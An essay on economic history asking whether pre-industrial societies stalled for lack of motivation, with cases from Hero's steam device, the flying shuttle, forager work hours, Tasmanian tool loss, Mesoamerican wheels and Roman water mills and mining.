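# Whether civilisations stall for lack of motivation, and what the industrial revolution says about technological takeoff

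## What it means for a civilisation to stall

A society stalls when its productivity does not rise over a long period, even if its population or total output does. For most of recorded history, people produced about as much per head as their great-grandparents had. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, describes the societies before 1800 as places where children relived their parents' lives and planted the same crops on the same land. Sustained growth began in Britain and spread from there.

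Long stalls are puzzling because some of the techniques behind later growth had ancient forerunners. In the first century AD Hero of Alexandria, a Greek engineer in Roman Egypt, described a hollow sphere that spins as steam escapes from two bent tubes. Steam was not used commercially until around 1700, the date that the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone (2015) gives for the first atmospheric steam pump in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* Thomas Newcomen's engine, which drained coal mines, followed in 1712. It is natural to infer that people in the roughly sixteen centuries between Hero and these machines did not much want what steam could offer.

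Historians once held a version of the view that societies stall because they lack the motivation to advance. According to an essay on the Roman economy in the magazine Reaction, Moses Finley and Karl Polanyi influenced scholars to suppose that people before the industrial age lacked "economic rationality", did not try to maximise profit and had little inclination to use new technology for economic ends. This is no longer credible, according to the essay, because archaeologists keep finding dense trade networks and mass-produced household goods across the empire. These finds are evidence that Romans cared about gain, but they don't show whether Romans were interested in new methods.

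### Five explanations

"Lack of motivation" covers too much to be tested as it stands. A weaver might never adopt a faster loom because he does not want more cloth or money (contentment), because he has worked out that the loom would cost more than it earned (no payoff), or because a faster loom has never occurred to him (no idea of improving). His guild might also forbid it (blocking), or no carpenter in his town might be able to build one (lack of means). Each explanation has to be tested with different evidence.

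Contentment means that people, or the elite whose choices counted, did not want more output or valued other things above it. The best evidence for it would be people who knew a technique, would have profited from it, and turned it down though nobody stopped them. Praise of the simple life is much weaker evidence, since people may praise a life they cannot escape. The American economic historian Walt Rostow (1959), in *The Stages of Economic Growth*, thought that traditional societies fitted their values to the limited horizons their members could see. If so, contentment is a result of the stall and not its cause. Evidence that people pursued gain wherever they saw it, as Roman landowners did when they bought slaves to farm huge estates for the market, counts against contentment.

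In the "no payoff" explanation, people wanted gain, but the technique would not have repaid its cost where they lived. *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (Devereaux 2022) gives the example of Newcomen's engine, which burned so much fuel that it was worth running only at a coal mine. The owner of an iron or gold mine would have had to cart the fuel in, and pumping with more muscle power would have been cheaper. If this is right, engines should have appeared first where fuel was cheapest and spread as they became more fuel-efficient, as Devereaux says they did.

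The explanation looks weak if a technique would have saved money at local prices but still went unused for generations. *Romae Industriae*, a reply to Devereaux, tries to show that something like this happened in Rome. The empire held Britain and its coal for more than 300 years, and Romans already used rotary power to grind grain, saw, pump water, work bellows and drive ore hammers. But that doesn't mean they had a use for a steam engine. The early engines gave a jerky up-and-down stroke, and a Roman miller would have compared one with a water wheel, which needed no fuel.

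A stranger explanation is that people had no idea of improving, so almost nobody thought to look for a better method even when there was something to gain. The historian Anton Howes defends this explanation in *Is Innovation in Human Nature?* with the example of the flying shuttle, which John Kay added to the English loom in 1733. Weavers used to pass the shuttle from hand to hand through the threads. Kay put a box at each side to catch it and a string to jerk it across. He added only wood and string, needed no science, and worked in wool, England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Good evidence for this explanation has to be a cheap, simple improvement that nobody made, among people who would have gained from it. The case would be stronger if, once the habit of improving caught on, improvements came in largely unrelated trades.

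Signs of constant tinkering in a stalled society would count against the claim that it stalled for lack of motivation. So would an obstacle that the historian had overlooked, which makes Kay's flying shuttle an awkward example. Howes says the shuttle was technically illegal because it saved labour, competitors pirated the patent at once, and angry weavers drove Kay to France. Howes takes this to show that no special reward motivated Kay, but it could equally explain why earlier weavers who had the same idea kept it to themselves.

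Kay's troubles are also a partial case of blocking, in which rulers, guilds, workers or voters who expect to lose by a technique, or fear harm from it, stop others who want it. The case is only partial because the weavers got rid of Kay, but pirates wanted his shuttle and it survived. To show that blocking explains a stall, we need evidence of a ban or a riot and of someone who was ready to use the technique, and ideally evidence that it was in use just beyond the opponents' reach. If people didn't use the technique even where nobody had the power to forbid it, blocking explains little. A firm that declines a technique because it would reduce the firm's own sales isn't blocking, since it stops nobody else and simply finds the technique unprofitable. Caprettini reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt expect this reluctance from market leaders.

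Lack of means is the simplest of the five explanations. The society did not have the knowledge, materials, skills or enough people for the technique. Devereaux thinks that even with full designs for Newcomen's engine, the Romans could not have built it without developing whole new technologies or casting every part in bronze. They had never had a reason to make good pressure cylinders, whereas Europeans by 1712 had spent three centuries working on them in the form of cannon. Failed attempts are good evidence for lack of means, and so is a technique that appears soon after the missing ingredient does. The explanation is much weaker if the same workshops were making other things that were just as difficult.

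More than one of these obstacles can hold a society back at a time. British textile makers in the eighteenth century badly wanted cotton goods that could compete with India's, but Goldstone points out that wanting them was not enough. Mechanised spinning also required engineers, artisans who could maintain delicate machines, a culture that valued innovation, and rules that let an entrepreneur profit without guilds or rulers suppressing him. He thinks all of these had to be present at once. If he is right, a society could overcome one obstacle and still stall because of the others, so it is hard to dismiss an explanation merely because removing the obstacle it names changed nothing.

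Contentment is plainly a matter of motivation. Having no idea of improving is too, in a looser sense, since Howes's weavers presumably wanted money but felt no urge to look for new ways of earning it. The lack of a payoff is a matter of incentives and blocking is a matter of power, and both presuppose that people want to get ahead. Lack of means is a matter of capacity.

If the reward for using a new technique doubled, people's response would depend on why they had not adopted it. Contented people would ignore the change. People put off only by the cost might now adopt the technique. Those who had never thought of improving anything would mostly carry on as before until they saw a neighbour use it. A guild's opponents would become keener, but the guild would remain as hostile as before. Where people lacked the means, many would try and fail. Historians cannot run this experiment, but how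 people responded to changes in wages and fuel prices is a fair substitute.

### When a technique counts as available

Whether a society "had" a technique depends on whether we mean its invention, first use or diffusion. Invention is the first working version, first use is when someone does ordinary work with it, and diffusion is its spread from the first users to other people, firms and countries. Economists call the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country the adoption lag. Hero's sphere is at most an invention, and Keyser, in *A New Look at Heron's "Steam Engine"*, argues that Hero never meant it to produce power. Steam was first put to ordinary work in the pumps of the early eighteenth century. Diffusion took far longer, because engineers did not have engines small and efficient enough to carry their own fuel along rails until the nineteenth century.

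The five explanations tend to apply at different stages. Where nobody thinks of improving things, there will be few inventions. An unprofitable technique may be invented but does not spread. Guilds and rulers mostly intervene after somebody has started to use a new technique.

To say that people neglected a technique, one has to show that it was available to them, and that takes four conditions:

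- Somebody in the society knew of it.
- Local people could build it with the skills and materials they had.
- It would have paid, at local prices.
- Someone could have kept enough of the gain to make the trouble worthwhile.

The condition about keeping the gain matters because ideas are easy to copy. Caprettini contrasts a plough with an idea. Two farmers need two ploughs, but when one farmer discovers that rotating crops raises the harvest, nothing stops the neighbour from copying it. This is good for the village but less good for the farmer who spent ten seasons finding out.

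The condition about knowledge can also be read too strictly. Nobody in 1700 knew of the flying shuttle, so if people must have known of the technique itself, it was not available, and no case could ever support the explanation that people had no idea of improving. For that explanation, it is fairer to require only that people knew about everything the technique was made from, as weavers knew about the wood and string in a flying shuttle.

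Rostow made a similar distinction in 1959, when he attributed the proportion of "technically available and potentially profitable" innovations that a society uses to the quality of its entrepreneurs. A technique can support a claim about motivation only if it meets all the conditions and still goes unused. If it fails any of them, there is a simpler explanation for why it went unused.

Judging what "would have paid" is hard because historians know how things turned out. Goldstone criticises arguments that start from the known outcome, find an earlier difference, and build a story to connect the two. Had China or India industrialised first, he says, historians could easily explain how constant wars had doomed Europe. They also have only one independent case to learn from. Devereaux infers the preconditions from Britain's path through coal, steam and textiles, and Jason Crawford objects, in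 The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*, that he gives no weight to other paths. Devereaux allows that other paths may exist but has not seen a plausible one. So a judgement that some technique would not have paid applies to the version Britain happened to develop, and may not hold for others.

### A better plough in a Malthusian economy

People may invent, use and spread a technique and still end up no richer. In a Malthusian economy, better techniques eventually feed more people but do not permanently raise income per head. This requires only a fixed amount of land and a population that grows when people eat better.

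Suppose a valley of 100 people harvests 1,000 sacks of grain a year, or 10 sacks each, and that at 10 sacks births just balance deaths. Someone introduces a plough that raises the harvest by a fifth. With 12 sacks each, more children survive. The extra hands grow extra grain, but each adds less than the one before because the land is no larger. (The figures below assume that the harvest rises with the square root of the number of people.)

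| | People | Harvest in sacks | Sacks per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| First harvest with the plough | 100 | 1,200 | 12 |
| Part of the way | 121 | 1,320 | 10.9 |
| When population stops growing | 144 | 1,440 | 10 |

The valley ends with 44 per cent more grain and 44 per cent more people, so each person eats as much as their ancestors did. Flat income per head therefore doesn't show that people lacked the motivation to improve, since a valley full of keen improvers would have it too if they improved slowly enough. Population is a better measure of improvement. Rostow (1956), in *The Relation Between Political and Economic Development*, gives the potato in Ireland and the sweet potato in China as crops that set off long population growth from the end of the seventeenth century.

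If the population can grow by 1 per cent a year, the valley needs another improvement as good as the plough about every 37 years just to keep its 12 sacks. To get steadily richer, it has to keep improving faster than that.

### Efflorescence and take-off

Some societies escaped this arithmetic for a time. Goldstone calls such episodes efflorescences, bursts of growth that last some generations and then fade. In a 2002 article in the Journal of World History, he counts medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China among them, and finds that population and living standards rose together, along with towns and technology. Caprettini says that none lasted more than a few generations before war, epidemics or natural disasters undid it. A few generations looks too short for Rome. The historian Willem Jongman, quoted in the Reaction essay, sees production and consumption per head rising there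 from about the third century BC to a peak around the first century AD.

Efflorescences are a particular problem for the view that civilisations stall because people are content. A people that grew richer for several generations can hardly have been indifferent to wealth throughout, so anyone who blames the later stall on contentment has to explain why people stopped wanting more. Explanations based on war or disease don't require such a change in motivation.

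A takeoff is a change from slow or fading growth to faster, self-sustaining growth, in which each advance makes enough further advances possible to keep growth from fading. The economic term comes from Rostow. Most people know it from his 1960 book *The Stages of Economic Growth*, but Smith, in *Historical growth modelling*, traces it to a 1952 book and to articles from 1956 and 1959. The 1956 article, *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth*, describes an interval of two or three decades in which an economy and its society change so much that growth afterwards is "more or less automatic". Rostow dated Britain's takeoff to 1783–1802. He also proposed a numerical sign of takeoff, annual net investment of at least 10 per cent of national income, but admitted that defining takeoff this way was essentially tautological.

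Those two decades are probably too neat for Britain. Goldstone's list of British innovations starts in 1700, and Caprettini, following the economic historian Joel Mokyr, describes a constant stream of small inventions and thinks "revolution" is the wrong word. Rostow's test for telling a take-off from what he called a "one-shot spurt" holds up better. An economy has taken off when it can lose its leading industry and find another. In his 1956 talk he compared two American booms. Industry grew quickly between Jefferson's trade embargo and 1815, then collapsed when British imports returned. The railway boom of the 1840s in the East also ended in a crisis and a depression, but in the 1850s Americans moved their investment to the West and growth resumed. Rostow thought that a take-off took about twenty years to establish, and until then it looks much like an efflorescence.

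## Small and isolated societies: unused wheels and lost tools

Foragers are the people most likely to have stalled because they were content. Some kept much the same tools for thousands of years, and a few lived beside farmers and declined to farm. In *Stone Age Economics* (1972), the American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called them "the original affluent society". He argued that people can be affluent by producing a lot or by wanting little, and that foragers wanted little. They got it in a few hours and spent the rest of the day sleeping, talking and visiting.

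Sahlins based his argument mainly on two surveys. In 1948 researchers timed two groups in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, one for a week and the other for two, and found that adults spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food. In 1964 the anthropologist Richard Lee spent four weeks recording who went out for food from a camp of !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari Desert. Adults worked about two and a half days a week at six hours a day, or about 15 hours a week. The camp took in 2,140 calories per person per day, and Lee estimated that people needed 1,975. Sahlins also cited an estimate of less than two hours a day for the Hadza of Tanzania. He put the general average at three to five hours a day per adult worker.

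The Hadza come close to passing the test for contentment, since they knew about farming, nobody kept them from it, and they turned it down as too much hard work. But Sahlins also thought that early farmers worked at least as long for their food as foragers did. If so, the Hadza may have wanted more and judged farming a poor way to get it. His explanation of why foragers owned so little is also weak evidence of contentment, because it is a "no payoff" explanation. People who move camp every few weeks have to carry everything they own, so a second copy of a tool is more trouble than it is worth. This holds even if people brought up to travel light come to dislike clutter.

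### What the working hours left out

The figures were less reliable than they looked. David Kaplan's *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000) collected specialists' criticisms of them. One of the Arnhem Land groups consisted of nine adults, with no children to feed, whom the researchers had picked up at a mission station and persuaded to live off the land. On the fifth day several of the men, tired of the diet, threatened to quit and walked to Oenpelli to buy flour and rice, before agreeing to carry on without them. Sahlins himself had warned against generalising from this survey. Lee's four-week study of the !Kung fell just before the leanest part of their year, from August to October.

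Lee had also counted only the search for food as work. When he later added toolmaking, cooking, butchering, and fetching water and firewood, the working week rose to 44.5 hours for men and 40.1 for women. He pointed out that people in industrial countries do their housework on top of a paid job, so the !Kung still had more free time. But their working week was nearly three times as long as Sahlins had reported.

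The !Kung were not clearly satisfied either. The demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with them, found that they were very thin and often complained of hunger all year round. About half of their children died. Kaplan also lists reasons why people who wanted more might still have rested. The G/wi, another Kalahari people, sat in the shade from about ten until four because walking in the sun risked heatstroke. In 1974 high winds destroyed most of the nut crop in one !Kung area, and people lounged about because they could find nothing worth gathering. A !Kung hunter who had killed several large animals would often stop for a while, since his neighbours would claim much of any further catch. One condition for calling a technique available was that its user could keep enough of the gain to make the trouble worthwhile, and this hunter couldn't.

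The anthropologist Jon Altman asks why, if foragers' wants are limited, those he knew in Australia were so eager for rifles, vehicles and televisions. His question doesn't quite refute Sahlins, because people may learn to want things by seeing them. The ethnographer Lorna Marshall, whom Sahlins quotes, expected this to happen to the !Kung as they met more Europeans. Foragers may well have been content with what they had before they met outsiders, but such contentment depends on not knowing of anything better, so it can't explain why they turned down opportunities they did know about.

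### The wheel in Mesoamerica

People in Mesoamerica, the region of Mexico and northern Central America where the Maya and the Aztecs lived, knew about the wheel but apparently never used it for work. Archaeologists have found no carts, but one of them, Gordon Ekholm, described small pottery animals with holes in their feet for axles, and clay discs that served as wheels, in *Wheeled Toys in Mexico* (1946). He argued that people there had understood the principle before the Spanish arrived.

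Some Mesoamericans, then, knew of the wheel, and carpenters could probably have built a cart, though cutting a strong, round wheel without iron tools would have been slow. But Mesoamericans had only dogs and turkeys, with no ox, horse or donkey to pull a cart, and much of the country is mountainous. Porters carried goods on their backs along paths that no cart could have followed, and canoes carried heavy loads wherever there was water. Carts would not have been useful enough for long-distance transport, and that seems sufficient to explain why nobody used them for it.

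The lack of draft animals doesn't explain the absence of handcarts. Northern Yucatán is flat, and the Maya built raised stone roads across it. A labourer can move more stone with a wheelbarrow than he can carry, and he needs no animal. Perhaps nobody thought of it. Europeans used carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages, so the step from cart to wheelbarrow can't be as obvious as it looks.

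The potter's wheel needs neither animals nor roads, but Mesoamerican potters shaped their wares by hand and in moulds. Moulds may have given them much of the speed of a wheel. The toys also may not have given them the idea, since a rolling disc has little in common with a disc that spins to shape clay, except that both turn. Both gaps fit the idea that it never occurred to people to look for a better method, but the absence of a tool is weak evidence for that, and there's no sign that builders liked carrying stone.

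### What Tasmanians stopped making

In Tasmania, people seem to have given up tools that their ancestors had used. Those ancestors walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, they recorded only about 24 kinds of tool there. According to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. He writes that the Tasmanians had either lost or never developed bone tools, fitted winter clothing, tools with handles, nets, fish hooks, barbed spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs.

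Archaeologists can show an actual loss for only a few of them. The evidence is strongest for bone tools. At Rocky Cape, excavators found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and 15 for every bone tool in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also vanish from sites across the island by about 3,800 years ago, although fish had earlier supplied perhaps a fifth of the meat. Everett Bassett suspects that the earlier fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals and that Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that people went on killing seals, so fish bones should have kept appearing.

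Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept only the loss of bone points as certain. They add that Tasmanians afterwards made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts that women had to swim beside and pull. But he agrees that some stone tools became smaller and finer over the same period, which is evidence against the idea that Tasmanians had lost interest in their tools.

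Tasmanians readily accepted other gifts from Europeans but refused fish in disgust. If their ancestors had once fished, they had stopped more than 3,000 years earlier, and Tasmanians may since have come to think of fish as most Europeans think of insects. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of why they stopped, whether from contentment or for some other reason.

Other scholars have argued that the tools were no longer worth making. One suggests that grease and ochre kept people warmer than clothes in a cold, wet climate, and another that seals and seabirds made fish unnecessary. Henrich tests this against Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which has a similar climate and lies about ten degrees further south. The foragers there also hunted seals and birds, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears, baited fishing lines and sewn capes, and they greased their clothes as well as their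 skin. Climate alone can't explain such a large difference. But there were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

### How a willing population can lose a skill

Henrich built a model in which a population loses skills even though everyone wants to keep them. Suppose N people are learning to make nets, and each copies the best netmaker of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, and a measures how far the most common result falls short. The results also vary, and b measures how widely. A few learners, by luck or experiment, do better than the person they copied.

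Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. With this curve, the average result is 0.577b above the commonest one, so the average learner falls short of the best netmaker by a − 0.577b. The same curve puts the best of N people b × ln N above the average of their own generation, where ln is the natural logarithm. A generation therefore gains b × ln N by copying its best member and loses a − 0.577b by copying badly:

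change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill stays level when this equals zero. Dividing by b and solving for N gives the smallest number of learners who can keep the skill up:

N* = exp(a/b − 0.577)

The ratio a/b measures how hard the skill is to learn. If a/b is 7, N* is exp(6.423), or about 616 people. If a/b is 9, N* is exp(8.423), or about 4,550. Each increase of 1 in a/b multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7.

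The Tasmanians numbered about 4,000 when Europeans came. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of them could have been learning a given craft, after leaving out children, old people and the sex that did not practise it. The table shows how three skills would change, in units of b, if the pool of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000.

| Difficulty (a/b) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 | Change per generation with 1,000 |
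|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

The easiest skill keeps improving, but more slowly. The middle one stops improving and starts to decline, and the hardest was already declining. This would explain how Tasmanians could refine their stone tools while their bone tools got worse, and why nobody brought the lost tools back. A gifted person might reinvent one, but with too few learners, the next generations would copy it badly until it disappeared again.

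In this model a society goes backwards because it has too few people, which is a lack of means rather than motivation. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (2009), add that large populations have more inventors. The economist Michael Kremer had made a similar point in 1993 by comparing regions isolated by rising seas.

But nobody has measured a and b for a net or a bone point, though Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would. Until they do, we can call a lost tool "hard" because people lost it, which lets the model fit almost any record.

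### Tests and objections

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). They put volunteers in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. Players watched demonstrations of an easy task, drawing an arrowhead, and a hard one, making a fishing net. They then tried the tasks over many rounds and could learn from others in their group. Larger groups' knowledge deteriorated less and improved more often, and they were more likely to keep doing both tasks. The experiment supports the mechanism, but groups of at most 16 people can't show that 1,000 Tasmanians were too few.

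The anthropologist Dwight Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), disputed that Tasmanian technology was maladaptive. He argued that foragers' tools vary with their environment and how often they move, and that population size explains little. Henrich replied in the same journal that Read had misunderstood the model.

Vaesen and colleagues object first to the assumption that everyone copies the best. In most small societies that ethnographers have studied, children learn mainly from their parents, and if they learn from nobody else, the simulations show no effect of population size. Henrich had foreseen part of this objection. He calculates that if people copy the best only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the critical population size, N*, stays the same. His equation gives this result because it assumes that children who copy their parents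 lose no skill on average. If children copied their parents as badly as they copied anyone else, N* would be much higher, and even large populations would struggle to keep difficult skills.

A further objection is that people who lose skill need not give up the tool. They can practise more, trade, or put up with a smaller catch. And to make a bone point, a Tasmanian had only to break a long bone and rub the end on something rough, which was surely simpler than weaving a basket. This is the most damaging point against Henrich's account of Tasmania, because his model predicts that the hardest skills go first. He partly answers it by suggesting that some of the bone tools were for making warm clothing, so the real loss may have been the harder craft of sewing. That is plausible but difficult to check, because hides rarely survive.

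Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food running short. Only two linked larger populations to more complex tools. One covered 10 groups in Oceania who farmed and fished, and the other covered 45 small societies that produced their own food. Four of the other six studies found that only environmental risk mattered.

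Henrich and several co-authors replied in 2016 that N should be the number of people who learn from one another, not a people's total population. A small band that often meets its neighbours may therefore belong to a large pool of learners. This is a fair reading of the original model, and it fits the Fuegians. It also makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists can estimate an island's population more easily than the number of people an apprentice there could watch at work.

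Canoes may be a better example than bone points of a loss that nobody wanted. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that people on the Torres Islands, in the north of what is now Vanuatu, could no longer build seaworthy canoes, though their ancestors must have arrived in them. Their bamboo rafts were useless for fishing and too flimsy for travel beyond their own islands. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands had also lost the craft, and by the mid-nineteenth century those on the largest island were slowly relearning it. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is too thin to establish a cause. But the islands had the raw materials, and the people relearning the craft had presumably not lost it because they were content without it.

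## Greece and Rome: steam devices, water mills and slavery

A shortage of people can hardly explain why the Romans never used steam power for practical work. At its height, their empire had about 60 million inhabitants, connected by sea routes and paved roads. Its engineers could also read Hero of Alexandria's description of a device spun by steam.

The device, called the aeolipile, had a closed cauldron of water over a fire. Two supports rose from the lid and held a hollow ball between them so that it could turn. One support was a pipe that carried steam into the ball. The steam escaped through two bent nozzles on opposite sides, and each jet pushed its nozzle in the opposite direction, turning the ball.

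The ball turned quickly but with very little force. A jet passes most of its energy to the ball only if the nozzles move nearly as fast as the steam, which leaves even a low-pressure boiler at a few hundred metres a second. A nozzle 15 cm from the axle would have to make well over 10,000 turns a minute to reach that speed. A metal ball on simple pivots could not turn that fast, so most of the energy left with the steam. The joint between pipe and ball wasted more energy, leaking if it was loose or rubbing if it was tight.

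If the device turned one part in 400 of its heat into motion, which is probably generous, it would have burned about 70 kg of dry wood and boiled away some 400 litres of water to match one labourer over a ten-hour day. Devereaux points out that each refill of water also had to be heated from cold. Romans could care a great deal about saving labour and still not use such a machine. It was also not an early version of the engines that later drained British coal mines, in which the atmosphere pushed a piston down as steam condensed beneath it.

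### Finley's landowners

The best-known argument that the ancient world lacked the motivation to innovate is based on what rich people valued. The historian Moses Finley made it in a 1965 article and in his book *The Ancient Economy* (1973). In *Innovation and Society in the Roman World*, Flohr (2016) traces its main ideas to lectures that the classicist Hermann Diels published in 1914. Diels thought that ancient aristocrats had little respect for technical achievement, and that slavery gave them little reason to look for alternatives to manual labour.

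Finley added that the elite did not try to maximise the return on their investments. He admitted some technical progress, but thought it never raised productivity much. When a population outgrew its food supply, people could only move to emptier land or conquer and tax somebody else. In the 1973 book he argued that status, legal class and slavery shaped economic life more than profit did. This is the contentment explanation applied to an elite, in which rich Romans could have had more output but preferred land and standing.

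Roman writers do sound disdainful of trade. In *On Duties*, written in 44 BC, Cicero called the craftsman's trade vulgar and said a merchant earned respect by retiring to a country estate. But in a letter of the same year, he complained that two of his shops had collapsed and mentioned a plan to rebuild at a profit. Devereaux thinks much of the elite's disdain was a pose. Landowners wrote most of the surviving literature, and a more sophisticated economy brought them competition as well as opportunity.

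Cicero's shops show that he wanted rent, but not that he was interested in better methods. Suetonius gives stronger evidence against Finley in his life of the emperor Claudius. He reports that some private investors offered to drain the Fucine Lake, in central Italy, at their own expense if they could keep the land they uncovered. These men also wanted land, as Finley could fairly have replied, but they were willing to pay for a very large engineering project to get it, so wanting land did not rule out an interest in technology.

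### Two stories about emperors

Suetonius also provides one of Finley's favourite pieces of evidence. An engineer promised the emperor Vespasian that he could haul heavy columns up to the Capitol cheaply. Vespasian paid him well for the idea but rejected it because he wanted to "feed the plebs", in the translation given in Wilson (2002), *Machines, Power and the Ancient Economy*.

This story is poor evidence that Romans didn't care about saving labour. The engineer evidently expected a low cost to appeal to the emperor, and the emperor paid for the idea. Wilson takes "feed" to mean paid employment. If he is right, the labourers were free, so the story isn't evidence that slaves made machines pointless. Nor did Vespasian clearly block the device, since he only declined to use it and the engineer could have offered it to a private builder. At most, the story shows that one emperor cared more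 about jobs in the capital than about saving money on one public project. Even that is uncertain, because Suetonius wrote some forty years after Vespasian's death and told the story to praise the emperor's generosity.

The other story is about unbreakable glass. A craftsman throws a glass vessel to the ground in front of the emperor, usually named as Tiberius. It dents, and the craftsman hammers it back into shape. In the version by the novelist Petronius, the emperor asks whether anyone else knows how to make the glass. When the man says no, the emperor has him beheaded so that gold won't lose its value. In the version by Pliny the Elder, who compiled an encyclopedia in the 70s AD, the workshop is destroyed for much the same reason. But Pliny adds that people told the story more often than they could vouch for it, and in Petronius's novel a boastful host tells it at a comic dinner party.

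No ancient glassmaker could have made such a vessel, so the story can tell us only what Romans found believable. Finley noticed that the inventor goes to the emperor for a reward and not to an investor who might put the glass into production. He has a point, since Rome had no patents and a Roman with a good idea may have had few ways of keeping the gain from it. But the inventor plainly expects his idea to pay, and the emperor kills him because he believes the new material would change the economy, so neither is content with things as they are. Flohr (2021), in *Innovation and invention*, takes reports of people bringing inventions to emperors as a sign that Romans could reward innovation, which is nearly the opposite of Finley's reading.

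### How common water mills were

Excavated machines are better evidence than anecdotes, and archaeologists have found water mills more often than any other machine. The Roman architect Vitruvius described a water mill in about 25 BC. As Smith explains in *The Pre-Industrial Source of Power*, a stream struck the blades at the bottom of an upright wooden wheel, and gears turned the motion through a right angle to drive the millstones. In a Greek poem usually dated to about the same period, Antipater tells the women at the hand mill to sleep late, because the goddess Demeter has sent the water nymphs to do their work. He clearly understood that the machine saved labour, and he celebrated it.

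Historians long believed that few Romans used the water mill. Munro (2002), in *Industrial Energy from Water-Mills in the European Economy, Fifth to Eighteenth Centuries*, still held that it became widespread only in the fourth or fifth century AD, when the western empire was losing people and running short of slaves. On this view, Romans ignored the mill for some five centuries and adopted it only when a labour shortage forced them to.

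The historian Örjan Wikander had already found a flaw in this account in 1984. Most of the surviving early literature is poetry, philosophy, drama and narrative history, whose writers had little reason to mention a mill. Many more law codes, saints' lives and monastery charters survive from the fourth century on, and their writers did have reason to mention mills. Written references to mills would therefore have increased even if the number of mills had not. Most of the mills that archaeologists had dug up by 1984 dated from the second and third centuries, but no surviving text from those centuries mentions a water mill.

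The case has since become stronger. Wilson, in *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world*, counted three times as many excavated mill sites as Wikander had known of 22 years earlier. Water mills were already in considerable use in the first century AD, and their use peaked in the second and third. Wilson found more mills per century from the Roman period than from the early Middle Ages. He considered whether this was because stone buildings had survived better than wooden ones, but many of the Roman mills in northern Europe were also wooden, and shifting rivers have had longer to wash away the older sites.

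This is good evidence that water mills spread early, but it doesn't show how much of the empire's flour they ground. Devereaux thinks the Romans had only begun a slow change from muscle to water power. That is compatible with Wilson's count, since even with a few thousand water mills, most of the empire's 60 million people would still have eaten flour from hand or animal mills.

The largest known mill complex was at Barbegal, near Arles in southern France, where an aqueduct fed sixteen wheels in two descending rows of eight. Archaeologists once dated it to the third or fourth century, which suited the idea that mills made up for a shortage of slaves, but excavations in the 1990s moved the date back to the early second century. Wilson cites an output of 20 kg an hour for a mill on the Danish island of Fyn. At that rate, sixteen wheels running twelve hours a day would grind about 3.8 tonnes,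 enough for nearly 8,000 people at half a kilogram each. Flohr calls Barbegal an extreme example. Still, someone paid for sixteen wheels and an aqueduct to grind flour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the elite saw no use for productive machinery.

### Machines in the mines

Roman miners used more powerful techniques than millers did. At Rio Tinto in southern Spain, eight pairs of wheels, one above another, raised water more than 30 metres out of the workings. At surface mines, miners released stored water to wash away soil and expose the ore, or ran a steady stream through gravel to sort it. They built long aqueducts to supply the water, and at Las Médulas in north-western Spain they brought down whole hillsides to reach the gold.

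The evidence for some of the machinery is weaker. At Três Minas, in northern Portugal, archaeologists have found hundreds of stone anvils from the first and second centuries, with hollows worn so evenly that a machine probably lifted and dropped the hammers. Wilson thinks water drove machines like these, but nobody has found proof, and people could have worked them instead.

Private producers stamped their names on lead from Spanish mines in the first century, and they presumably paid attention to costs. Their lead mining is therefore harder to dismiss as a special case than imperial gold mining, which historians who doubt that Romans thought economically can set aside. At Las Médulas, for example, an emperor who needed gold for his coins may well have ignored the expense.

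Wilson argues that machines and water power had an important effect on the Roman economy, and that the end of large-scale hydraulic mining in the third century may have damaged it. On this account, the Romans stopped using a technique that had worked. War, exhausted deposits or a government that could no longer maintain the aqueducts would explain this better than a loss of interest in gold.

Greene (2000), in *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world*, complained that historians treated ancient stagnation as a fact when it was only an interpretation. He thought Finley was so influential because he reached readers far beyond classics and archaeology. Most specialists now side with Greene and Wilson, and Kolb (2015), in *Epigraphy as a Source on Ancient Technology*, calls the stagnation thesis outdated. But according to Flohr's account of the debate, the historian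 Walter Scheidel still has doubts and thinks the Romans mostly absorbed and spread techniques from the Greek east, which was not enough for lasting growth in income per head. Mills and water-lifting wheels fit that description rather well, and better than glass-blowing or Roman concrete. Craftsmen in the Levant invented glass-blowing in the mid-first century BC, not long after Rome took control of the region, and builders in Italy developed Roman concrete.

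### Whether slavery made machines pointless

Finley's other reason for stagnation was cheap forced labour, which gave owners little reason to buy machines. But owners had to buy slaves, feed them and replace them when they died or escaped. A machine that did the work of five slaves saved most of that expense.

Prices from AD 301, when the emperor Diocletian tried to cap what people could charge across the empire, give an idea of the sums. Wilson quotes the limits for millstones:

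| Item | Maximum price in denarii |
|---|---|
| Stones for a hand mill | 250 |
| Stones for a donkey mill | 1,250 |
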